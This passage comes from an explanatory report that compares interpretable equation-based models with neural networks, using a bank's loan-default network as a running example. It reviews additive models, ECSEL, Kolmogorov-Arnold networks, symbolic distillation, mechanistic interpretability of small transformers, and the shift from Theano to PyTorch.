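A loan officer could read each curve as a plot, even if it has no short formula. The plot of f₃, for example, would show her how much each further missed payment counts. The drawback is that an input's effect can't depend on the other inputs. In the loan network, a missed payment counts less against richer applicants, but in an additive model it would have to count the same whatever the applicant's income. Modern versions allow a few terms that combine two inputs, which a reader can view as heatmaps.

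Models learned as equations are usually compared with boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that their additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, was about as accurate as boosted trees on five data sets, though they were testing their own product on a small sample. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 data sets and ranked the Explainable Boosting Machine below well-tuned boosted trees on average.

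Opaque models have also become more accurate since Rudin wrote. TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without further training. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, tested it on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it took under three seconds and was more accurate on average than a combination of the best older methods tuned for four hours. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best opaque model, at least on small tables.

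Average rankings don't show how much accuracy a particular bank would lose, since a model can rank first by being only slightly more accurate on many data sets. Even a small loss can matter, because for a bank with 100,000 applicants, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong predictions. Whether a readable model is worth those extra errors depends on how many mistakes staff can catch because they can read it, and the experiments on apartment prices give little reason to expect many.

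### ECSEL, a classifier in one equation

Additive models replace one formula with several plots. A stricter test of Rudin's claim would require the whole model to be a formula. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, trained classifiers whose score is a sum of terms like

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · x₃^β₃

where training chooses the coefficient α and the exponents. The loan-default equation in *How Simple Can It Get?* has this form too. ECSEL avoids PySR's random search because the developer fixes the form and the number of terms in advance. Only numbers are left to find, so ordinary gradient methods can train it, with a penalty that pushes unneeded exponents towards zero. It is therefore close to what advocates of a return to equations have in mind, since the developer writes an equation, software trains it by gradient, and the result is sometimes short enough to read.

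Lumadjeng and colleagues compared ECSEL with logistic regression, two tree-based methods, a support vector machine and a neural network on 11 data sets from medicine, finance and criminal justice, among other fields. ECSEL came within a percentage point of the best method on nine. It fell further behind on the other two, in which one class was very rare. These results are encouraging for Rudin's claim, although the comparison included no pretrained model such as TabPFN.

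On the COMPAS data, ECSEL was right 68.5% of the time, and XGBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, was right 68.2% of the time. Neither ECSEL's formula nor XGBoost's hundreds of trees predicted reoffending well, possibly because the available inputs don't contain much more information.

ECSEL's most impressive result was on a data set of liver patients, where it reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for XGBoost. Those percentages match a test group of 116 people, so ECSEL classified only four more people correctly. The difference was larger in the smaller class, where ECSEL identified 14 of 33 people and XGBoost identified two. That could matter a great deal in a clinic, but 33 people are too few to be confident that the advantage would hold elsewhere.

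In a separate test, Lumadjeng and colleagues predicted which visitors to an online shop would buy something. ECSEL did not have the best accuracy, but it found 75.7% of the buyers, compared with 66.4% for XGBoost. Its model was a single term with seven inputs:

z = 0.10 · (R^1.09 · S^0.66 · V^0.47 · M^0.07) / (E^0.41 · A^0.14 · B^0.04)

E is the rate at which people leave the site from the pages a visitor viewed, V is the value of those pages, and R is their value relative to the exit rate. The other variables are shopping intensity (S), the month (M), use of administrative pages (A) and whether the visitor has been to the site before (B). Doubling R multiplies the score by 2^1.09, or about 2.1, while doubling E reduces the score by about a quarter. Each exponent therefore has a clear meaning that is the same for every visitor.

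The formula is harder to use than it looks. ECSEL needs positive inputs, so the software first rescales them, for example to a range from 1 to 10. If the bank used ECSEL, zero missed payments might become 1, and "doubling" would refer to the rescaled number. Every part of the shopping formula is also positive, so z is always above 0 and σ(z) is always above 0.5. Read as a probability, σ(z) gives every visitor a better than even chance of buying, although only 15.5% of visits ended in a purchase. Lumadjeng and colleagues therefore predict a purchase only when the score is above 0.559, and they warn that the scores may not be accurate as probabilities. The scores can still sort visitors into two groups, but a bank that wanted to set interest rates by the probability of repayment would have to correct them first.

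ECSEL also recovered known equations at a rate of 95.9%, compared with 59.1% for the best of three rival methods. Lumadjeng and colleagues had chosen collections with many equations of ECSEL's own form, so this mainly shows the benefit of guessing the right form in advance. That guess is often good in physics, where 45 of the 100 equations in a standard collection from Richard Feynman's lectures have this form, but nobody has a comparable collection of true equations for lending.

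### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, are an attempt to keep the power of a neural network while making its parts readable. Instead of using weights and a fixed curve such as σ, a KAN learns a separate curve for each connection and simply adds the results:

h₂ = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃)

After training, a user can replace each curve that resembles a parabola or a sine with that function. If this works for every connection, the whole network becomes a formula. With several layers, the formula can still be very long, and a loan officer may understand h₂ no better than before.

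KANs attracted much attention in 2024 because they seemed more accurate than ordinary networks of the same size. Yu, Yu and Wang tested this in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024) by giving both kinds of network the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. The KANs were better at reproducing mathematical formulas, but ordinary networks generally did better on tables, images, text and sound. When the researchers gave ordinary networks the flexible curves that KANs use, those networks matched or beat the KANs on formulas too, so the advantage had come from the curves rather than from the arrangement that was supposed to make KANs readable.

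Shukla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for physics in *A comprehensive and FAIR comparison between MLP and KAN representations for differential equations and operator networks* (2024). The original KANs were less accurate and less efficient than ordinary networks at solving differential equations. Versions with a different type of curve did about as well as ordinary networks, but their training sometimes failed, depending on the random starting values. KANs may therefore be useful where someone expects a formula to exist, but these comparisons give developers little reason to switch for accuracy.

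### An equation for cloud cover

Climate science has one of the clearest examples of a learned equation that performs nearly as well as a neural network. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells often tens of kilometres wide, too coarse to represent individual clouds. Each model therefore needs a rule that uses average quantities, such as humidity and temperature, to estimate how much of a cell is cloudy. More detailed simulations take too much computation to run for a century of climate, but they can supply the data to train such a rule.

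In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler, Gentine and Eyring (2024) trained neural networks to predict cloud cover and also searched for equations with PySR and other software. Their preferred equation has 11 fitted numbers and accounted for 94% of the variation in cloud cover, which they describe as comparable to the performance of neural networks. It also reproduced the distribution of cloud cover better than an established formula used by climate scientists.

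When the researchers moved from simulations to a data set based on real weather observations and readjusted each model to it, the equation also adapted better than the other schemes, including the networks. It had so few numbers to refit that it could probably learn the new conditions from less data.

The researchers guided the software's search by selecting the inputs step by step and imposing physical conditions, for example that more humid air shouldn't be less cloudy. A bank could similarly require that a missed payment never help an applicant. But cloud formation follows the same physical laws everywhere, whereas repayment depends on layoffs, illnesses and divorces that the bank's data doesn't record. A short loan formula might match a neural network's accuracy mainly because neither can predict these events.

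### Images and language

No short learned formula competes with neural networks at recognising images or generating text. One obstacle is the size of the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a formula within PySR's default limit of 30 symbols could use at most 15 of them. Another obstacle is that pixels have no fixed meaning. In the loan data, x₃ is always the number of missed payments, but the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a cat's ear in the next.

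Someone could reduce an image to a few meaningful quantities, such as the width of a tumour, and fit an equation to those. The equation would be readable, but if a neural network measured the tumour, the network would still do the most difficult part of the task. Similarly, tools such as SymTorch fit formulas to parts of trained networks, so developers still have to train a network.

Language may not have compact laws. Grammar has some regularity, but a useful language model must also store an enormous number of separate facts. Nobody can derive the capital of Australia from the capital of France, so any formula that supplies both must contain both facts. Buchberger's difficulty in defining "cooperate" applies to much of the vocabulary. Domingos can write a transformer in a dozen equations because the facts are stored in the weights, which those equations don't specify.

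Nobody has ruled out undiscovered regularities that would allow much smaller language models. But Suzuki and Wang's inequality implies that a model that performs well on complex answers cannot have a description that is both short and completely faithful. Language models have become some of the best tools for finding equations in other fields. A bank could ask one to propose a formula for its loan data, then test the formula and use it without the language model. The loan officer could read every term of the formula, even though nobody could explain in the same detail how the language model arrived at it.

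## Attempts to extract equations from trained neural networks

A bank could also train its network in the usual way and then extract an equation from it, which researchers call symbolic distillation. This has worked well in physics, mostly when researchers designed the network so that one part had to compute one simple quantity. When researchers tried it on language models, they got formulas with odd errors or variables that nobody can name. A distilled formula may even predict better than its network, which is welcome in science but means that the formula doesn't accurately describe what the network does.

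### Fitting a formula to one part

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, set out the general method. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, turned it into a software library for PyTorch, which works like this:

1. The user picks one part of a trained network, such as a layer, and runs the network on sample data. The software records everything that enters and leaves that part.
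2. PySR searches for formulas that reproduce each output from the inputs.
3. The user picks one formula from PySR's list, or lets the software pick the one with the best balance of length and accuracy.
4. The software removes the original part and puts the formula in its place.
5. The rest of the network trains a little longer, to adapt to the formula. This is possible because gradients can pass through the formula.

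Most of the searches in their experiments took 5 to 15 minutes on a laptop chip.

In the loan network, the whole score is a better target for distillation than the hidden unit h₂. The bank already has a one-line formula for h₂, so distilling it would add nothing new. For the score, PySR might find a close approximation that uses fewer than 21 numbers.

The network also makes larger searches manageable. Suppose a quantity depends on a sum of 100 terms, where one formula gives every term and another is applied to the sum, and there are a billion candidates for each formula. A direct search would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned the two functions as separate parts, PySR can fit them one at a time and search only two billion candidates.

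### Force laws from simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues simulated small groups of particles under various forces and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network's design mirrors Newtonian mechanics. One part takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second part, N, turns the sum into an acceleration.

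If the message has only as many numbers as space has dimensions, it has to encode the force. N must give the right answer for one message and also for the sum of several, and forces add, so

N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

This makes N linear in the messages, so each message is the true force with its coordinates mixed or stretched. If a message has 100 numbers, the network can spread the force across them. In a two-dimensional test with an inverse-square force, the true forces explained 0.4% of the variation in an unrestricted network's main message components, and 99% when the researchers penalised large messages.

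Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four forces and five versions of the network. They tried to distil two message components for each force, so each version could yield up to eight correct formulas.

| Version | Limit on the message | Correct formulas | Average error, inverse-square force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (100 numbers) | 4 of 8 | 24.1 |
| Bottleneck | Two numbers from the start | 8 of 8 | 25.3 |
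| L1 | Penalty on large values | 6 of 8 | 21.7 |
| KL | Random noise and a penalty | 4 of 8 | 57.8 |
| Pruning | Cut from 100 numbers to two during training | 8 of 8 | 23.8 |

The count of correct formulas is lenient, since it includes those with a small stray constant or one direction missing. Even so, the standard network yielded half as many correct formulas as the pruned one, though it predicted about as accurately. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether anyone could extract an equation from a network.

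For one message of the pruned network, PySR's loss fell from 0.051 to 0.026 and then to 0.013 as the formulas grew from 14 to 18 symbols, and hardly fell after that. Apart from a constant factor and a small offset, the formula of length 18 is

m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³

where m₂ is the mass of the other particle, Δx and Δy are the differences in position, and r is the distance. This is an inverse-square force, because Δx/r³ is 1/r² times the direction Δx/r. The mixture of Δx and Δy is the change of coordinates that the linear argument allows.

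The extracted formula omits the receiving particle's mass, m₁, although the simulated force is proportional to m₁m₂. The network had learned the acceleration that the force causes, in which m₁ cancels. So the formula describes the network correctly, but someone who read it as the force law would be wrong by a factor of m₁.

In all these tests, the researchers knew the answer in advance. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula, using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each clump is. They extracted

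δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

where M is the clump's mass, C₁ to C₃ are fitted constants, and e adds up a contribution from every neighbour that grows with its mass and shrinks with its distance. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand.

They then withheld the densest fifth of the clumps from training. On those clumps the network's error was 0.142, more than double its error on the training data, while the formula's error rose by only a tenth, from 0.081 to 0.089. This is good evidence that a formula can capture a pattern better than the network it came from. As with cloud cover, though, the same physics applies to both the training data and the withheld data. A bank that trained its model in a boom couldn't assume that the same relationships would hold in a recession.

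Distillation has also moved from simulations to real machines. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) modelled a six-joint industrial robot. Their network learns the robot's inertia, potential energy and friction separately and combines them through the standard equations of mechanics. They report that formulas distilled from these components kept high predictive accuracy and took less computation than the network. As with the particles, engineers had decided before training what each component would represent.

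### Known equations and chaotic motion

A physics-informed neural network trains on a few measurements and a loss term that penalizes violations of a differential equation supplied by the researchers. PyTorch computes the derivatives for that penalty by automatic differentiation. Tan and colleagues trained three such networks on ten data points each and then distilled them.

| System | Exact solution | Distilled formula |
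|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Travelling wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.63t) |

The match is impressive, although PySR missed the oscillator's small phase shift. But the researchers already had the governing equations, and the solutions are in textbooks. The network did estimate two physical constants it had not been given, the rate at which heat spreads and the speed of the wave. The method cannot be used for a problem like lending, where nobody has a governing equation to put in the loss function.

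A harder test used the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, so tiny errors grow quickly. Tan and colleagues hid the three quantities by mixing them at random into ten. Their network first compressed the ten quantities back to three, then used a small inner network to predict how the three would change. They distilled the inner network into three formulas.

The original network was more accurate on the training trajectory, with a squared error of 8.2, compared with 15.5 for the formulas and 12.5 for the formulas after further training of the surrounding layers. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas had much lower errors than the network, with or without that extra training. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory by learning a patchwork of rules.

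The distilled formulas predict well and reproduce the Lorenz system's two-lobed shape, but they are still not the Lorenz equations. The Lorenz equations contain only constants, single variables and products of two variables, and this remains true under any linear change of coordinates. Two of the distilled formulas contain products of three, such as 0.01x₁x₂². A physicist who tried to interpret each term would therefore be looking for mechanisms that don't exist.

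### Formulas from language models

Tan and colleagues also asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to do arithmetic and fitted formulas to its answers. For the product of two three-digit numbers, a and b, the software chose

b · (a + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin a))

For 484 × 726, the formula gives 351,219, close to the correct 351,384. For 223 × 100, the formula with its constants as printed gives about −152,000, because the denominator is almost zero. Llama's answer is unlikely to have been anywhere near that.

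The plain formula ab was also on PySR's list, but the longer one got the better automatic score. PySR also listed the correct formulas for addition and temperature conversion, but it never found the one for counting the 1s in a six-digit string. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes systematic errors. The errors may well be systematic, but the sine is weak evidence of what causes them, because it was one of the few functions available to PySR and the experiment covered only questions and answers, not the model's internals.

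Their other experiment did work on the internal layers of a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 feed-forward layers, each of which takes in and returns 1,536 numbers. This is far too many for PySR, so the researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, using a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then replaced each layer with eight formulas. They measured how much this harmed the model using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The intact model's perplexity was 10.79.

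| Layers changed | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

When one layer was changed, practically all of the damage came from the compression, not the formulas. This was a limited success, because removing the layer altogether raised perplexity by only 0.565, and using the formulas instead avoided about a fifth of that increase. The researchers had also picked the layers that mattered least. In the second layer of the network, compression raised perplexity by 4.8, and the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

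Tan and colleagues present this as a way to make language models faster, and replacing one layer sped the model up by 2.4%. They argue that versions with up to seven replaced layers offer a competitive balance of speed and quality, but their measurements support this only up to four. With five layers replaced, the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B, 14.21, but processes 5,302 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while Llama processes 6,048.

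The experiment does even less for explainability, because each of the 32 inputs to a formula is a weighted mixture of 1,536 unnamed numbers. A reader would face the same problem as with h₂ in the loan network eight times in each layer.

Formulas are easier to read when their inputs have names. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, distilled the networks that control simulated animals on a grid. Each network has 300 weights, takes in 11 quantities such as the grass to the left or the animal's energy, and chooses one of five actions. A policy of always moving towards the most grass would be

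argmax(g_left, g_up, g_right, g_down, g_here)

where argmax picks the direction with the largest value. Instead of searching for each formula, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on random formulas and their behaviour, so that it could write one down directly from examples of an animal's choices. They report that it was much faster than an evolutionary search and more accurate on average. Accuracy here means how often the formula chooses the same action as the network.

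### Why classifiers are harder

A classifier may output only a distorted version of the quantity it uses, like the loan network that ranks applicants by the income left after debts, x₁(1 − x₂). Sebastian Wetzel describes a way to deal with this distortion in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*. If the quantity the classifier uses is g, its output is f = φ(g), where φ is invertible but may have no short formula. Fitting f directly with PySR would fail, because PySR would have to find φ as well.

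The gradients remove the distortion. By the chain rule,

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g

so the gradient of f always points along the same line as the gradient of g, whatever φ is. For an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of half that, ∇g is (0.5, −4). If the network outputs g³, its gradient is 12 times as long, (6, −48), but the ratio between the two numbers is the same. It means that one more percentage point of debt cancels out $800 of income. Wetzel therefore scales every gradient to length 1 and has PySR look for a formula whose own scaled gradients match the network's.

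The method cannot distinguish g from g³ or eᵍ, an ambiguity much larger than the rescaling people sometimes describe. It recovers how the network ranks applicants but not the cut-off or the probability of repayment. To get those, the bank would have to fit a separate curve with g as its only input. The proof also assumes that the inputs vary smoothly over a connected region, which would not be true of a table with occupations or postcodes. In six tests with two to six inputs, the method recovered the exact form of the rule four times and a good approximation twice. Fitting a formula directly to the class labels recovered three of the six.

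A seventh test shows that a formula fitted to the labels can differ from the one the network uses. In one class of the data, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product could separate the classes. Symbolic regression on the labels chose x₁x₂, but the network had used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Both formulas sorted the data correctly, but they would classify a new case differently if x₁x₂ were slightly above 1 and x₃x₄ far below. Loan data contain many such overlaps. If stated income and salary deposits usually rise together, a formula fitted to past approvals may include only one of them when the network relied on both, and the bank would then give a refused applicant the wrong reason.

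A less ambitious approach is to fit a formula that only has to hold near one applicant. SymTorch includes one such method, SLIME, which replaces the straight-line approximation of the popular explanation tool LIME with a formula from PySR. Tan and colleagues tested both tools on a network trained on German credit records with 61 inputs. For each of five applicants, they compared the explanations with the network on hundreds of slightly altered versions of the applicant's record. SLIME's formulas usually came closer than LIME's approximations to the network's probabilities. For each applicant, the two tools matched the network's yes-or-no decisions equally often.

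For one of the five people, both agreed with the network only 5% of the time when cases were weighted by their similarity to hers, although SLIME's formula matched the network's probability for her own case almost exactly. A bank that used the formula to tell her what change would have reversed the decision could easily have misled her, because the answer depends on how the network treats similar cases.

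### Working out the algorithm instead

Symbolic distillation fits an equation to the behaviour of part of a network without examining its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm from the weights, which sometimes also produces an equation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37.

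A distilled formula for the whole network would be a + b mod 113, which the researchers knew before they started. They wanted to know how the network computes it. It turns out to treat each number as an angle. The network first converts a and b into sines and cosines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, for a few whole numbers k. It then combines them with the school identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

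to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. Finally it gives every possible answer c a score of about

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so all five cosines equal 1. For c = 38, they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the five weights αₖ all equal 1, the right answer scores 5 and c = 38 scores about −2. A network with more than 200,000 weights thus reduces to one equation with five fitted numbers.

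This equation explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but Nanda and colleagues have stronger evidence for it than that fit. They found its sines and cosines inside the network and tested the equation by removing some of them, and few distilled formulas have passed such a test. Removing the five key frequencies left the network no better than chance, while removing all the others made it slightly more accurate.

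The equation describes only that network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers named this algorithm the "clock" and found networks that solve the same task with a different algorithm, the "pizza". Some networks run several algorithms in parallel. An auditor who has decoded one version of a model would therefore need to check again after the bank retrains it.

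An analyst may fail to find a short equation in a trained network because she is looking at its weights in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from networks that multiply modulo 113, which seemed to use every frequency and so suggested an algorithm with no short description. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 6. Ordering the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies and showed that the network multiplies by adding angles.

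Both tasks come from textbook algebra, so researchers knew which mathematics to try. Equations are harder to extract from larger models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles for its position in repeating cycles. Certain components take the helices for a and b and produce the helix for a + b. The researchers in this study wrote equations for the helix and approximate ones for individual neurons. They suspect that the model combines the angles with the same trigonometric identity as the small transformer, but they could not isolate that step, so their explanation of the addition itself is still a hypothesis. They also warn that a model may use several methods at once, and that models of different sizes may use different ones.

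Researchers can also build a transformer so that its algorithm is easy to extract. *Weights to Code* (2026) divides a transformer into isolated parts with only a few inputs each. PySR can then recover exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂, and software assembles them into a short program. As with the particles, success depends on a design decision made before training, so developers of large language models would have to accept these restrictions from the start.

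### Orbits without Newton's law

Even a formula that describes a network well may be false about the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used PySR to find the law of gravity its answers implied.

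The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

This formula does not include distance, and it makes the force nearly the same everywhere because a cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. PySR recovered Newton's law in every sample from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure.

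Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules and behaves as if each sample had its own law. The extra training complicates this conclusion, because the formulas summarise what the network produced after it was trained on forces, not what it computed while predicting orbits. PySR also always returns a formula, even when no short one fits, so the double cosine may just mean that PySR found no pattern. Either way, the transformer did not need Newton's law to make excellent predictions.

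In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler set-up and varied how many past positions the network was given.

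Given 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. Given only two, it encoded the gravitational force instead. Two positions are enough under Newton's laws, because the current and previous positions determine the next one. The network given 100 positions predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose a network only for its accuracy would therefore have picked the one that encoded Kepler's ellipse rather than Newton's force.

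They found these quantities with linear probes, which test whether a quantity the researcher already has in mind can be read from a network's internal values. Someone who had never heard of force could not have used a probe to find it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network never outputs an equation and suggest adding symbolic regression to look for one.

A bank would have to decide whether it wants a formula to explain its network's refusals or to predict repayment. Explaining refusals requires reproducing the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, while predicting repayment only requires matching what borrowers do. If the bank distilled its network into a formula that predicted better than the network, as happened with dark matter and the Lorenz system, it would have good reason to use the formula for future lending decisions, which it could then explain exactly. But it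 would still need to explain the network's decisions to the people already refused.

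## What developers and regulated firms have chosen in practice

Machine-learning developers once widely used software that took equations as input, but most gave it up because ordinary code was easier to write and debug. Tools that convert code back into a computation graph have since become common, but developers adopted them for speed and deployment, not explanation. Many lenders still use short formulas, especially where a regulator has to approve the model. Elsewhere in lending, firms seem mostly to have responded to the demand for explanations by adding post hoc explanation tools to opaque models.

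### Theano and the symbolic graph

Between 2008 and 2017, researchers at the University of Montreal developed Theano, a Python library very close to what advocates of a return to equations want. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. To train the loan regression, the bank's developer would declare the inputs and the four parameters as symbols without values, write the formulas for p and L, and ask for the gradient. Theano would work back through the graph in reverse mode, but it would return an expression for each derivative instead of a number. The developer could then write the update rule, θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, in the same notation. Once the whole description was written, Theano would compile it into a program and run it on the data.

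Because Theano held calculations as symbolic expressions, it could improve them before running anything. It simplified xy/y to x, removed duplicate calculations and replaced formulas that lose accuracy through rounding with more accurate equivalents. For example, the loss for a borrower with score z who repaid is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 20, the loss is about two billionths, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e⁻²⁰ to 1 and gives a loss of exactly 0. Theano could substitute a function that computes ln(1 + x) accurately when x is tiny.

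Al-Rfou and colleagues justify the symbolic approach by its speed, memory use and numerical accuracy. They also built an interactive viewer for the graph, which helped developers find errors and slow steps. By 2016 about 250 people had contributed code to Theano, and users were downloading its packages 38,000 times a month. TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, also required users to build a graph before running it.

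Al-Rfou and colleagues acknowledge that the approach had drawbacks. A symbol has no value until the program runs, so developers had trouble finding the source of a mistake. The time Theano needed to improve a graph grew faster than the graph, and some models with nested loops took hours to compile until Theano's developers cut this to minutes. Loops also needed a special operation, which became awkward as researchers designed more irregular models. *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023) reports that development ended in 2017.

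### Why developers moved to PyTorch

Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017. It runs each operation immediately and records it so that it can compute the gradient afterwards. In *PyTorch* (2019), Paszke, Lerer and colleagues accept that building a graph of the operations in advance makes the whole computation visible and can improve speed. They rejected this approach because it made software harder to use and debug and limited what users could express.

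To see the value of h₂ for one applicant, a developer using PyTorch adds a line that prints it. In Theano, she would have had to compile a function with h₂ as one of its outputs, or attach test values to the inputs beforehand. Paszke and colleagues value this easy access because it helps developers "to understand how a model works and whether its results are correct". A demand for understanding did therefore influence the choice of software, but it favoured ordinary code, because these developers were testing a program and needed to see numbers more than formulas.

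Speed doesn't explain the switch. Paszke and colleagues were willing to give up 10% of PyTorch's speed for much simpler software, and it came within 17% of the fastest competitor on six test models. In its developers' own tests in 2016, Theano was slightly slower than TensorFlow and an older library, Torch, on image networks, but slightly faster than both on two of three text networks.

PyTorch spread quickly among researchers, and 296 papers submitted to the 2019 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, mentioned it. *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) considers it more intuitive than TensorFlow for people used to ordinary programming. PyTorch's success shows that developers could do without symbolic derivatives, but it does not establish that they dislike equations, because PyTorch also had Facebook's engineers behind it, while Theano came from a university laboratory.

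### How graphs came back

Al-Rfou and colleagues had already suggested combining the two styles, so that developers could write ordinary code and software could compile the parts that ran repeatedly. Google built a version of this for TensorFlow, described in *TensorFlow Eager* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2019). The extension runs operations immediately by default but lets developers mark functions for conversion into graphs. To convert a function, the software runs it with placeholders instead of numbers and records the operations, a process called tracing. JAX, another Google library, works similarly. PyTorch added a comparable feature, torch.compile, in 2023. It extracts graphs from Python code and returns to normal execution wherever it can't.

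Agrawal and colleagues give practical reasons for using graphs. A compiler can rearrange a graph to save time and memory or run parts of it in parallel, and a company can deploy it on machines without Python. A standard image network trained just as fast without a graph on one graphics processor, but graphs helped considerably with models made of many small operations and on Google's own AI chips. They advise writing and testing ordinary code first, then converting only the parts that are too slow. A developer who followed this advice would have no graph for a model that already ran fast enough, even if someone needed that model explained.

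A traced graph can also mislead a reader. For example, the bank's code might add a small random error to incomes during training, using NumPy, a standard Python library that TensorFlow does not trace. Tracing would run that line once, get perhaps 0.3, and store it as a constant, so the graph would add 0.3 to the income in every round of training. An auditor reading the graph would see exactly what the software computes, but she would find an unexplained constant where the developer had intended random noise.

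Converting existing code can be a lot of work. If an ordinary "if" depends on the data, the developer has to replace it with TensorFlow's own version, because tracing records only the branch that runs. Tracing also unrolls ordinary loops, which can produce a huge graph. Agrawal and colleagues warn that some functions are too difficult to convert correctly, and that developers may have to split them into convertible and non-convertible parts. They also say that modelling languages that accept only graphs have steep learning curves and are poorly suited to models whose structure depends on the data. A bank with years of working Python code would have to do this rewriting before it got any explanatory benefit.

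### Where equation-based tools have lasted

Engineers never gave up on equations to the same extent. They use symbolic tools such as CasADi to plan the movements of robots and vehicles, and equation-based languages such as Modelica to simulate cars or power plants. JuMP and ModelingToolkit have similar users. The developers of PyMC, a package for Bayesian statistics, relied on Theano to derive gradients and took over its code, which led to PyTensor.

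In these fields a model usually starts as equations, so nobody has to extract them from existing code. The equations also help the solver. Suppose an engineer is planning how a crane should move a load without swinging it, and describes the crane with four quantities at each of 100 moments. That gives 400 unknowns and about 400 equations, so the table of derivatives has about 160,000 entries. But the laws of motion connect each moment only to the next, so each equation contains at most eight of the unknowns, and at least 98% of the entries are zero. A solver that uses this structure can skip most of the computation.

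The terms in the crane's equations also have physical meanings, which makes them easier to explain than h₂. This advantage comes from the physics, and engineers had it long before anyone passed a law about automated decisions. The loan network has neither advantage. Every hidden unit uses every input, so hardly any of its derivatives are zero, and no law of finance supplies its equations.

### Two kinds of model in the same banks

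Many European banks use one model to decide who gets a loan and another to calculate how much capital they must hold in case borrowers default. Banks need a supervisor's permission to use their own capital models, known as internal ratings-based (IRB) models, and to make any major change to them.

In late 2021, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, asked banks how they used machine learning in the credit risk models that help set their capital requirements. Its *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) reports that most institutions used some form of regression in these models, and only a few used random forests (collections of decision trees) or other machine-learning methods. Banks that used machine learning for credit risk did so mainly to decide on loans.

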